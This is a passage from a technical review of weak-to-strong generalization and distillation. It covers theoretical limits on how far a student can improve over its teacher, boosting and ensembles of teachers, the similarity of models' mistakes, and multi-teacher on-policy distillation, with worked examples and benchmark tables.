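In their first setting, Zeinalpour and Najafi isolate the effect of **a limited number of training points** by removing the other three advantages. Teacher and student are linear models with $p$ parameters each, trained to convergence without a penalty. When a model has fewer examples than parameters, many settings fit the data perfectly, and training finds the one with the smallest weights. The student learns from $m$ new inputs that the teacher has labelled. If $m$ is at least $p$, the labels determine every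 parameter, so the student copies the teacher exactly. If $m$ is smaller, the student recovers the teacher's parameters only in the directions that its inputs cover and has zero in the others.

Suppose a linear model has two parameters, whose true values are (1, 0) and whose values in the teacher are (0.9, 0.6). The first input coordinate has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 0.01, so the teacher's error is $0.1^2 + 0.01 \times 0.6^2 = 0.0136$. The student trains on a single input, (1, 0.1), which the teacher labels 0.96. The smallest parameters that fit this label are about (0.95, 0.095), which give the student an error of 0.0025. With almost any second input, the student would recover both of the teacher's parameters and have the same error as the teacher. If the student instead trains only on (0.1, 0.1), its parameters are (0.75, 0.75) and its error is 0.068, five times the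 teacher's.

On average, the student keeps more of the teacher's parameters in directions where the inputs vary a lot. If they vary equally in all directions, it loses signal and error in the same proportion and cannot gain. Zeinalpour and Najafi assume that the variance in the $i$-th direction falls as $i^{-\alpha}$, and that the teacher learned from noisy labels. For very large models they find the following:

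- If $\alpha$ is between 1 and 2, the student beats the teacher whenever $m$ is a fixed fraction of $p$ below one.
- If $\alpha$ is between 2 and about 2.41, $m$ must also exceed a critical fraction of $p$.
- With a single training point and little noise in the teacher's data, the student does no better than the teacher.

In a second setting, the student has more random features than the teacher and again trains to convergence. The scarcer of training points and student features now limits how much of the teacher's error reaches the student. Adding too many training points destroys the gain when they are the scarcer of the two, but adding more helps when features are scarcer. Zeinalpour and Najafi connect this with a 2025 study of distillation in language models by Busbridge and colleagues, who found that labelling more and more examples eventually eliminated the student's lead over the teacher,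 even when the student was much larger.

### The quadratic limit

Medvedev and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the student can improve on its teacher. If errors are scaled so that always predicting zero has an error of 1, a teacher with error $L$ produces a student with error at least $\tfrac{3}{4}L^2$. This lower limit is 0.0075 for a teacher with an error of 0.1, and about 0.61 for a teacher with an error of 0.9.

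The two-component example shows where the square comes from. A teacher that does as well as its features allow captures only a share $1-L$ of the truth, or 0.8 in the example. The student starts from zero and moves towards the teacher's predictions. It can discard the false component, but it cannot learn from its training data that 0.8 should be 1. The shortfall of $L$ therefore remains and adds $L^2$, or 0.04, to the error. A student whose features line up differently with the truth can do slightly better, which explains the factor of three quarters.

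The limit applies to any number of student features, including features from pretraining. A chain of students doesn't avoid it either, because each student can only shrink what it receives from the one before. Medvedev and colleagues conclude that a student cannot become accurate by learning from a teacher that is slightly better than chance. Boosting can build an accurate model from many weak ones, but it uses true labels in every round.

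Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, show that the limit can be reached. Their inputs are points on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, and their targets are spherical harmonics, wave-like functions whose degree measures how finely they vary. For a teacher with $d^{\alpha}$ units and a target of degree $k$, the teacher's error is roughly $d^{-(\alpha-k)}$ if $\alpha$ exceeds $k$. A very wide student that stops training at the right time has an error of roughly the square of the teacher's. With 100 dimensions, a target of degree 2 and 100,000 units, the teacher's error is about 0.1 and the student's about 0.01, ignoring constant factors. If $\alpha$ is below $k$, the teacher learns almost nothing and the student barely improves on it. The proof relies on an assumption about the random features, which agrees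 with their simulations.

The improvement can be smaller if the target combines components of several degrees. The student takes a different amount of time to learn each one, so by the time it has learned the slowest, it may already have picked up errors that stopping earlier would have avoided.

Students can do much better in a different theoretical model. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* studies classification with teacher labels that are barely better than random guesses, and in some conditions the student still generalises almost perfectly. This is probably because a classifier only has to put each example on the right side of a boundary, so a tiny but consistent lean towards the right answer is enough, just as a network can learn digits from labels that are mostly wrong. Under squared error, the same lean would count as a nearly total failure. The student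 in this theoretical model also has better features than its teacher.

### When the gain is small or absent

How much a student can gain depends on why its teacher is wrong. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask whether the student's error can fall faster than the teacher's as the number of training examples $n$ grows. At 10,000 examples, an error that falls as $n^{-0.5}$ is 0.01, while one that falls as $n^{-0.8}$ is about 0.0006. Wu, Chen and colleagues divide the teacher's error into variance, which comes from noise in its training labels, and bias, which would remain without noise.

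| Teacher | Can the student's error fall faster? |
| --- | --- |
| Optimally tuned | No |
| Poorly tuned, mostly variance | Yes, with the right penalty and size |
| Poorly tuned, mostly bias | In some settings |

A student can filter out noise in the teacher's predictions because the noise spreads over many weak components. But if the teacher has lost part of the signal, for instance because its penalty was too large, its labels no longer contain that part. Some of what Wu, Chen and colleagues call bias can be filtered, though, because they include errors that come from having few random features, such as the 0.4 in the example above.

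In the most favourable cases, the student's error falls at the best rate any method could achieve, even if the teacher's error never falls to zero. But if the teacher was badly tuned, the student may only be making up for that, and a properly tuned teacher could have achieved the same rate. The "no" in the first row applies only to the rate, so a student could still beat a well-tuned teacher by a constant factor.

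The student's prospects of surpassing its teacher are worse if the teacher's labels are biased towards particular wrong answers. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a language model first infers a hidden "concept", such as the kind of answer a question calls for, and then answers accordingly. The pretrained student already knows how to answer under each concept, but it has to learn from the teacher's flawed labels how often the target task uses each one.

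In weak training, the student fine-tunes on the weak labels. In label refinement, the student sees some weakly labelled examples in its prompt, writes new answers, and trains on those. Refinement generally beats weak training in practice because the student writes the answers itself, but the student can infer the wrong concept from the examples. Suppose it initially assigns equal probability to two concepts, and the examples in the prompt are nine times as likely under the right one. The student then chooses the right concept 90% of the time. The other 10% of its new labels follow the wrong concept, and collecting more labels of the same kind does not reduce that share.

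Somerstep and colleagues prove that neither method converges to the truth as data accumulates. This is consistent with the misfit theorem, which guarantees only that the student beats the teacher. The student that learned $y = 3x$ halved its teacher's error, but no amount of data from that teacher would bring it to $y = 2x$. Somerstep and colleagues also describe an idealised procedure that does recover the truth by statistically separating the hidden concepts. It needs both the weak labels and data from the pretrained model, and they do not expect it to be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. In their test on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weak labels, and refined labels worked less well than answers from a capable model.

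### How close are these models to language models?

Most of the proofs assume fixed features, and many assume that the answer is a single number. Fine-tuning a language model usually changes its features, and its answers are long sequences of tokens. Wu, Zhang and colleagues defend linear models as a stand-in because very wide networks behave during training much like linear models with fixed features, and they cite a 2023 study which found that this approximately describes the fine-tuning of language models. *From Linear to Nonlinear* analyses a student that learns its own features, but this student is a two-layer image network trained on artificial data.

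The student's starting point is probably the most important difference. Medvedev and colleagues' limit applies to a student whose predictions start from zero, and they make an exception for students that continue from a pretrained model, as language model students do. In the AIME experiment by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, for instance, the student was well ahead of its teacher before it trained on any weak labels.

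The theory fits some results from language models. As the misfit theorem would suggest, Burns and colleagues' students gained more when they disagreed more with their teachers, and almost nothing when the teachers' errors were trivial to copy. But trainers can't yet use the theory to decide when to stop training or how many examples to label. In the simple models, the best stopping time and the critical number of training points depend on how the truth is spread over the student's features, and nobody knows that in advance for a language model.

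## Are many weak teachers better than one?

In the simplest theoretical models, one teacher that is barely better than chance cannot make a student accurate, but many such teachers together can do much better. The classical proof is boosting, which needs true labels. Distillation often lacks these, so researchers have tried to get some of boosting's benefit with few or no true labels.

### Boosting

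In 1988, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether any method that learns to do slightly better than guessing can be made almost always right. Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, proved that it can, for yes/no questions. He trains three models with the same weak method:

1. Model 1 trains on ordinary labelled examples.
2. Model 2 trains on a mixture in which model 1 is right half the time, so imitating model 1 is useless.
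3. Model 3 trains only on examples where models 1 and 2 disagree.

The three then vote. If each has an error rate of at most $a$ on the kind of examples it was trained on, the vote's error rate is at most $3a^2 - 2a^3$, the same as for three voters who err independently. Condorcet's theorem has to assume independence, whereas Schapire gets the same guarantee by controlling what each model trains on. An error rate of 40% falls to 35.2%. Three such trios can then vote, and after six levels of voting, with up to 729 models, the error rate is about 0.2%. However, the weak method must beat chance on every mixture of examples, including mixtures of mostly hard ones.

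Yoav Freund and Schapire later developed AdaBoost, which trains models one after another instead of in nested trios. Each labelled example has a weight, and the weights add up to one. If $\varepsilon$ is the total weight of the examples a model gets wrong, its vote in the final decision counts

$$\alpha = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

The method then multiplies the weight of each mistake by $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$, rescales all the weights and trains the next model on them.

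Suppose ten examples have a weight of 0.1 each, and model 1 gets examples 1 to 3 wrong. Then $\varepsilon$ is 0.3 and the model's vote is 0.85. The weight of each mistake rises to 0.233, and after rescaling, each mistake has a weight of 0.167 and every other example 0.071. The three mistakes now make up half the total weight, so model 1 would score 50% on the reweighted examples. Model 2 has to learn something else to do better than chance. The table continues the example for two more rounds.

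| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight of each of examples 1–3 | 0.100 | 0.167 | 0.106 |
| Weight of each of examples 4–6 | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.167 |
| Weight of each of examples 7–10 | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.045 |
| Examples the new model gets wrong | 1–3 | 4–6 | 7–10 |
| Weighted error | 0.300 | 0.214 | 0.182 |
| The new model's vote | 0.85 | 1.30 | 1.50 |

The models get seven, seven and six of the ten examples right, but their weighted vote gets all ten. The vote is closest on examples 7 to 10, where models 1 and 2 outvote model 3 by 2.15 to 1.50. A plain majority vote would also get all ten right, because the reweighting made the models err on different examples.

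Every round depends on knowing which examples the current model got wrong, and the teachers' outputs alone don't show this. If a trainer without true labels used the teachers' majority answer instead, then wherever the majority was wrong, the right answer would count as a mistake and the next model would be trained to give the wrong one.

### Boosting small language models

Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025) use boosting in *EnsemW2S* to build a better group of teachers from a limited set of true labels. A language model's answer is a series of tokens, so they treat each token of each correct answer as a separate example with its own weight. In each round, they fine-tune a new copy of a small model on tokens sampled according to these weights.

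They also change the vote. The usual extension of AdaBoost to many classes adds the logarithm of the number of classes minus one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this adds 10.4 to every vote, so models with error rates of 20% and 30% get votes of 11.8 and 11.2 and count almost equally. Agrawal and colleagues instead use

$$\alpha = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon} + \log\frac{\varepsilon_0}{1-\varepsilon_0}$$

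where $\varepsilon_0$ is the small model's error rate before fine-tuning. If $\varepsilon_0$ is 40%, the two votes are 0.98 and 0.44. A model gets a positive vote only if it makes fewer errors than the pretrained model did.

All the small models run side by side to answer a question. At each position, the software averages their next-token probabilities, weighted by their votes, and picks a token. Every model then continues from that token.

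In the main experiment, the teachers were copies of Qwen2.5-3B, trained in at most five rounds, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B. Agrawal and colleagues trained the teachers on one half of each dataset and had them label the other half. The student trained on both halves. The table shows accuracy on two sets of factual questions and one set of math questions.

| | ARC | Quartz | Math-MC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
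| Single teacher | 54.0 | 81.3 | 61.7 |
| Boosted ensemble of teachers | 57.0 | 85.2 | 64.0 |
| Student, truly labelled half only | 56.0 | 83.5 | 62.9 |
| Student of the single teacher | 56.7 | 85.0 | 62.9 |
| Student of the ensemble | 58.7 | 88.1 | 65.0 |
| Student ceiling | 59.4 | 88.8 | 65.9 |

The ensemble's student beat the ensemble on all three datasets and came within a point of the student ceiling. The most informative baseline is the student trained only on the truly labelled half, because anyone who can train the teachers can also train this student. Adding the ensemble's labels raised accuracy over this baseline by 2.1 to 4.6 points, compared with at most 1.5 points for the single teacher's labels.

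The ensemble's student also beat the ensemble in six tests on harder questions or a different dataset. The gap was largest when the models were trained on easy mathematics questions and tested on hard ones. The ensemble scored 37.0%, its student scored 59.7%, and the student trained only on the easy questions with their true labels scored 49.0%. The ensemble's student must owe much of its score to its own pretraining, because it did so much better than its teachers.

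Agrawal and colleagues also prove that the ensemble's training error shrinks exponentially with the number of models, if the tokens are independent and each new model beats the pretrained one. In practice, the whole ensemble scored only 2 to 4 points above a single teacher on the three datasets in the table. The proof concerns training error, and tokens in a sentence are not independent. The models also start from the same pretrained weights and learn from the same labels, which limits how much reweighting can make them differ.

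### Letting the student pick the specialist

The teachers in Liu and Alahi (2024), in *Co-Supervised Learning*, are specialists. Each is a simple classifier that uses features from AlexNet, the old image network that served as a teacher in OpenAI's experiments. The student is a similar classifier on top of DINOv2, a much stronger vision network. The difficulty is to decide which specialist should label each image when nobody knows the right answer. Their method uses the student's own guess:

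1. The student trains on labels from a generalist teacher that covers every class.
2. For each image, the method picks the specialist whose output is closest to the student's current guess.
3. The student trains on the chosen specialists' labels, and steps 2 and 3 repeat with narrower specialists.

The student's guess only has to select the right specialist. If the student mistakes a cello for a violin, a specialist that covers both can still supply the right label, but if different specialists cover them, the image goes to one that was not trained on cellos. The method also discards images on which the specialist and student disagree too strongly.

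Liu and Alahi divided the 1,000 classes of photographs in ImageNet among two, four and then eight specialist teachers, so that each of the eight covered 125 classes. When they used the true labels to assign each image to the right specialist, every doubling raised the teachers' combined accuracy by more than five points. When they used the student's guesses instead, the gain was about two thirds as large. Part of the gain comes from the assignment itself, since choosing among 125 classes is easier than choosing among 1,000, and when the student assigns the images, that help comes from the student rather than the teachers.

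With eight specialists, the student's PGR was more than 15 points higher than with a single generalist. On DomainNet, whose images range from photographs to quick sketches, six specialists in different styles raised it by 17 points when they gave single answers and by 14 points when they gave soft labels. PGR is measured here against the student ceiling, with the student of a single generalist as the baseline. The experiments cover only image classification, so language models may behave differently.

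### Why the likeliest move acts like a vote

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can outplay every person it learned from. They trained models with 50 million parameters on chess games from the website Lichess. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models learned to predict the text of each game, move by move, without being shown a board or being taught the rules.

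Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty. The models rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached a rating of about 1500, but only when they nearly always played their most likely move. The third model did not exceed 1500. No player in the training data was rated above the limit, so a model that exceeds its limit outperforms its best single teacher. The ratings are approximate because Stockfish's rating on Lichess was uncertain by about 45 to 60 points at each level.

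Suppose three players face the same position. Each finds the good move 40% of the time and otherwise makes a blunder, a different one for each player. A model trained on all three learns their average, which is 40% for the good move and 20% for each blunder. If it picks moves according to these probabilities, it plays the good move 40% of the time, as often as its teachers do. If it always plays the most likely move, it plays the good one every time. This works like a vote, because the good move is the only one that all three players support.

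Lowering the temperature towards zero shifts probability to the most likely option. Zhang and colleagues prove that without this shift, a model that perfectly imitates a mixture of players cannot beat the best of them, because its average result is the mean of theirs.

The improvement came mostly from a small share of positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, sampling at near-zero temperature raised the estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0% on average, but by more than five percentage points in some positions. The share of moves matching Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

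Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third model failed because better players' moves are less varied. In common positions, mostly openings and endings, the players rated up to 1500 did choose more similar moves than the weaker groups. This fits the voting explanation, but they could not measure it in rarer positions. They also stress that removing errors is not evidence of new ideas that no human expert could find.

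The comparison is less favourable when the teachers are language models, because a model, unlike a person, can be set to play its most probable move. Zhang and colleagues also tested language models with up to 7 billion parameters on reading-comprehension questions, and lower temperatures improved their answers without further training. A fair test therefore has to run the student and its teachers at the same temperature. Otherwise, part of the student's lead may come from a setting that would have helped the teachers too.

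### Shared misconceptions and missing facts

Voting fails when most teachers believe the same wrong thing. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied what else a student can gain from many teachers. They invented a network of facts so that the student could not already know any of them. Simulated experts with partly wrong knowledge of the network wrote paragraphs about it, and the student, a small language model (GPT-2), learned from those paragraphs.

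When each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and independently made up the rest, the student of 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. But at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%. As with the noisy digit labels, the right answer was usually the most common one.

In another experiment, each expert knew about some areas and wrote about those more often. With enough experts, the student's accuracy was nearly perfect, even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Accuracy improved further as experts kept more strictly to what they knew.

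This can work even without a vote. Let $r_a$ and $r_b$ be the accuracy of two teachers on a kind of question, and $g_a$ and $g_b$ the share of the training answers that come from each. A student that reproduces the mixture can beat both only if, averaged over all kinds of question,

$$(r_a - r_b)(g_a - g_b) > 0$$

so the better teacher on a subject must supply more of the answers there. Take two teachers that score 60% and 30% in their strong and weak subjects. If both answer everything equally often, the student's average is 45% in each subject. If each supplies 90% of the answers in its strong subject, the student scores $0.9 \times 60 + 0.1 \times 30 = 57\%$ in both. This beats each teacher's overall average of 45% but not the best-teacher envelope of 60%.

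In the most interesting experiment, Abreu and colleagues tested a model on facts that no single expert knew. For example, one expert might know who a person's employer is and another where that employer has its headquarters, and the model had to combine the two to say where the person's employer is headquartered. They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the experts' separate facts, along with 80,000 combined facts whose two halves belonged to the same expert. On combinations across experts, it scored 34%, compared with 20% for guessing from simple word associations. Varying the phrasing of the separate facts raised the score to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%.

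Measured by individual questions, the student clearly surpassed its teachers, because it answered questions that none of them could. The conditions were favourable, though, because the experts in this experiment never stated anything false. Writing out the intermediate step also reduces the task to recalling two facts, each known to a different expert.

### Judging a teacher by what the student inherits

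Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, argue that trainers should not choose teachers by accuracy alone, because students inherit some errors and leave others behind. Like the misfit theorem, their analysis assumes squared error and fixed features, so the student inherits only the part of a teacher's error that it can represent. The student's error is

$$\text{student's error} = A + \lVert \text{inherited error} \rVert^2$$

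where $A$ is the error that would remain with true labels. In one of their examples, the teachers have an error of 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These numbers would follow if $A$ is 2 and the teachers' error consists of parts of 4 and 1, of which the student inherits the smaller part in one case and the larger in the other.

The same criterion determines when an additional teacher helps. Suppose the student inherits an error of $(2, 0)$ from its current teachers, which adds 4 to its squared error. One candidate teacher would pass on $(1.9, 0)$, which adds 3.61, and another would pass on $(-1, 2)$, which adds 5. The second candidate is worse alone but more useful in a mixture, because its error in the first direction has the opposite sign. With a weight of about 46% on it, the errors partly cancel and add only 1.23, while no mixture with the first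 candidate gets below 3.61. Li and Cai's general condition is that a new teacher helps if its inherited error overlaps with the current one by less than the current one's squared size, which is 4 here. Both candidates meet this condition, but the overlap is 3.8 for the first and −2 for the second.

Applying the criterion requires knowing the truth. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the inputs and all the teachers' answers are identical but the truth differs. The best weights for the two teachers are 5/8 and 3/8 in one case and the reverse in the other, so the right weights cannot be determined from any amount of unlabelled data. However, only a modest number of true labels is needed. The loss from imperfect weights is inversely proportional to the number of labels, grows with the number of teachers, and does not depend on how many features the student has.

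Their only tests are simulations. When the teachers' errors were spread evenly in all directions, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 (1 would mean identical rankings). It fell to 0.34 when the errors were concentrated in some directions. It is still unknown whether the errors of real language models behave like this.

### How alike are models' mistakes?

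Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much real models' mistakes overlap. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so their measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

$c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, calculated from the models' probabilities, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement of two independent models with the same accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would both be right on 49% and choose the same wrong option on another 3%. If they agree on 76% instead, $\kappa$ is $(0.76-0.52)/0.48 = 0.5$. A value of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree.

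They then trained three students with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from four teachers with 1 to 3 billion, one teacher at a time, on 15 language tasks. Students gained more when their mistakes before training were less like the teacher's, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this is because a student gains more from a teacher that is better than it is. After controlling for the difference in accuracy, the correlation weakened to −0.35 but was still statistically significant.

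| | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Student before training | 75.1 |
| Teacher | 79.2 |
| Student after training on the teacher's labels | 82.5 |
| Student ceiling | 86.3 |
| Questions that either the teacher or the ceiling model gets right | 89.2 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that students can learn things from weak teachers that they would not have learned from true labels. Their evidence is that the student correctly answered 42% of the questions that the teacher got right and the ceiling model got wrong. I think this overstates the case. Any two training runs of the same model will differ on some hard questions, so a second student trained on true labels would also have got some of these right. The last row of the table is also too high a target, as is any score that comes from choosing the best model for each question.

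For anyone who plans to use many teachers, their more important finding is that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They grouped 130 language models by accuracy and compared only models from different developers, using two collections of difficult questions. The difficulty of the questions explained little of the similarity. The pattern was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and their preliminary analysis suggests that a different architecture may not be enough to avoid it. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the overlap among current ones may differ.

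Using another model as a judge does not solve the problem of missing true labels either. When Goel and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-72B to judge written answers, it accepted 71% of those from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama had been more accurate when the same questions were multiple choice, getting 51% right compared with 41% for the smaller Qwen. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. A judge that shares the teachers' misconceptions would approve the wrong labels that a trainer needs it to reject.

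These results suggest that when teachers are trained on much the same web pages, the number of teachers is a poor predictor of how much the student can gain. Ten good general models may share most of their remaining mistakes, and a weak model that makes different mistakes may not be accurate enough to help. Teachers with different training data or specialities are more promising, especially if a trainer has enough true labels to tell which teachers to trust on which questions.

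## How are several teachers merged into one language model today?

Developers of large language models avoid much of the difficulty in choosing among unreliable teachers by training their own. They copy one model several times, train each copy on one subject, and distil all the copies into a single model. Because they know the subject of every training question, they know which teacher should judge the answer. In 2026, many of them adopted multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), in which the student writes the answers and the matching teacher scores every token.

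Developers merge several teachers because training a model on one subject tends to damage its performance on others. In a blog post about four developers' technical reports, Xu (2026) writes, for example, that reinforcement learning on mathematics shortens a model's reasoning and hurts its open-ended writing, and that training a model to use tools weakens its results in science and mathematics. A developer who trains a model on one subject after another can therefore lose at each stage some of what the model gained in the previous one.

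### Three stages

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe the procedure that the Chinese company Xiaomi uses for its own models:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on worked examples from every subject.
2. Copy the result once per subject, and train each copy by reinforcement learning with whatever check suits the subject. For mathematics this is a known answer, and for programming it is a sandbox that runs the code. These copies are the teachers, and they don't change afterwards.
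3. Return to the model from stage 1 and make it the student. It answers a mixture of questions from all subjects. Each answer goes to the teacher for that subject, which computes how probable it finds each token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

All the teachers are same-origin teachers, meaning they start from the same checkpoint as the student. Their predictions are therefore already similar to the student's, which keeps training stable. Training the teachers separately also lets teams work on different subjects in parallel, and if one team's run fails, only that run has to start again.

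The teacher only has to score the student's answer, which takes far less time than generating one. Ma and colleagues run each teacher as a separate service that scores finished answers while the student generates others, and they report almost no added delay.

### The loss, and one token worked through

The student minimises the reverse KL divergence, averaged over the tokens of its own answer:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_S \,\|\, p_T\big)_t\right]$$

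Here $y$ is the student's answer, $|y|$ is its length in tokens, and $p_T$ is the probabilities from the teacher for that question's subject. At each position $t$, both models see the question and the student's answer up to that point.

The full divergence needs the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary. Ma and colleagues' main version uses only the token $y_t$ that the student actually wrote, and calculates what reinforcement learning calls an advantage:

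$$A_t = \log p_T(y_t) - \log p_S(y_t)$$

If the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the student does, $A_t$ is positive and training raises the student's probability for that token. If the teacher assigns a lower probability, training lowers the student's. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the same update, but it computes one advantage from the final result and applies it to the whole answer, which may be thousands of tokens long, whereas a teacher provides a separate advantage for each token.

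Suppose the student is solving $3x + 5 = 12$ and is about to write its first step.

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| divide | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.10 |
| subtract | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.85 |
| multiply | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

If the student writes "divide", the advantage is $\log(0.2/0.6) = -1.10$ and training makes "divide" less likely. The probabilities must still add up to one, so the other tokens gain in proportion to the probabilities the student already gives them. Training therefore raises the score of "subtract" three times as much as that of "multiply". The teacher's strong preference for "subtract" does not affect this step. Zhang notes this weakness in his survey, where he writes that a negative signal suppresses a token without indicating a replacement that the teacher supports.

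Over many samples the problem mostly disappears, because the student also writes "subtract" 30% of the time, and that token then gets a direct boost. On average, the push towards "subtract" is about nine times the push towards "multiply". Weighted by the student's probabilities, the three advantages average −0.405, which is the negative of the reverse KL divergence at this position. The single-token update is therefore a noisy but unbiased estimate of the update from the full loss.

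Ma and colleagues limit the advantage to between −5 and 5, so a token that is a million times less likely under the teacher than under the student counts no more than one that is about 150 times less likely.

They also tested a version that compares the two models on the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position. If the loss simply leaves out the other tokens, it is lowest when the student moves probability to them and gives each of the 64 only about 37% of the teacher's probability. Adding $p_T - p_S$ to the loss for each of the 64 tokens corrects this, so the loss is lowest when the two models agree. This version did about as well as the single-token one, or slightly worse.

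### A comparison on one model

Ma and colleagues compared MOPD with other ways of combining the same abilities. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, and three subjects. The AIME contests of 2025 and 2026 tested mathematics. IFBench and IFEval tested whether the model obeys detailed instructions, such as limits on length or format. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from software projects, tested programming. All the methods began from the same stage 1 model:

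- Joint training runs reinforcement learning on questions from all subjects at once.
- Sequential training runs it on instructions, then mathematics, then programming.
- Fine-tuning on teachers' text has the specialists write answers, which the student imitates.
- Weight merging combines the specialists' parameters directly, without further training. Plain averaging takes the mean. Task arithmetic adds up the changes that specialist training made to each parameter.

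To compare subjects with different room for improvement, they use a normalised score like that of Fang, Hong and colleagues, where 0 is the starting student's accuracy in a subject and 1 is the specialist's. A mean of 1 corresponds to the best-teacher envelope. The first three columns of numbers can be calculated from the accuracies that Ma and colleagues published.

| Method | Mathematics | Instructions | Programming | Mean |
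| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain weight averaging | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.328 |
| Sequential training | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.775 |
| Fine-tuning on teachers' text | 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.65 | 0.824 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.857 |
| Joint training | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.882 |
| MOPD | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.937 |

MOPD has the highest mean and the most even results. In sequential training, accuracy in mathematics fell while the model was training on programming, which is the damage MOPD is meant to avoid. Plain averaging and task arithmetic both need no training. Plain averaging loses most of what the specialists learned, but task arithmetic comes within a tenth of MOPD.

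The MOPD student still falls short of the envelope. It beat the specialist on only one of the five benchmarks, AIME 2026, by 65.3% to 63.7%, and lost by 3.3 points on AIME 2025. Beating a teacher on one benchmark isn't unique to MOPD, since a student fine-tuned on teachers' text also beat its teacher on one benchmark, IFBench, by 81.0% to 78.4%.

MOPD's lead over joint training is less certain than it looks in the table. About three fifths of it comes from the programming benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, where MOPD solved 50.4% of the 500 problems and joint training solved 48.8%. That is a difference of eight problems, and each model attempted each problem once, so chance alone could easily produce it. MOPD's lead over sequential training and plain averaging is much larger and probably real.

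Ma and colleagues also emphasise that MOPD needs less training than joint training, but this is true only if the teachers' own training is left out. MOPD reached roughly the teacher's level after about 25,000 answers on instructions and 30,000 on programming, while joint training needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each subject. The teachers' reinforcement learning took another 150,000 to 175,000 answers each, so MOPD needs somewhat more training in total. Its advantage is that a developer can redo one subject with little training once the specialists exist.

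### MiMo-V2-Flash

In January 2026, Xiaomi used the method for a much larger model, MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active for any given token. According to Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the model's specialists covered web search, programming, general tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety. The programming specialist trained on about 120,000 interactive tasks.

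A fast program generates the student's text, and a separate program trains the student. The two can calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Xiaomi weights each token by the ratio of the two probabilities and discards tokens whose ratio is too far from one.

The results table compares the student before and after MOPD with the best teacher for each benchmark. "Self" means the best teacher was the student's own earlier checkpoint, whose score appears under "Before".

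| Benchmark | Before | Best teacher | After | Difference from teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | +0.2 |
| HMMT February 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 | +1.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 | +0.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | −0.8 |
| Tau2-Bench (tool use) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 | +0.7 |
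| Tau2-Bench, telecom (tool use) | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 | +0.3 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 | −6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 84.7 | self | 84.9 | +0.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 84.9 | self | 84.3 | −0.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (knowledge) | 21.2 | self | 22.1 | +0.9 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | self | 86.2 | −3.9 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | self | 54.1 | +4.1 |

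The student beat the best teacher on eight of the twelve benchmarks, the strongest result so far for a student of several teachers at this scale. But five of the benchmarks had no specialist teacher. For those subjects, the teacher was an earlier checkpoint of the student, used mainly to keep it from losing what it knew, so beating that teacher shows that the student improved but not that it surpassed another model. The student improved on three of these five benchmarks and got worse on two. Its creative writing score fell by almost four points even though the teacher for it was the student's earlier self, so learning from the other teachers probably caused the loss.

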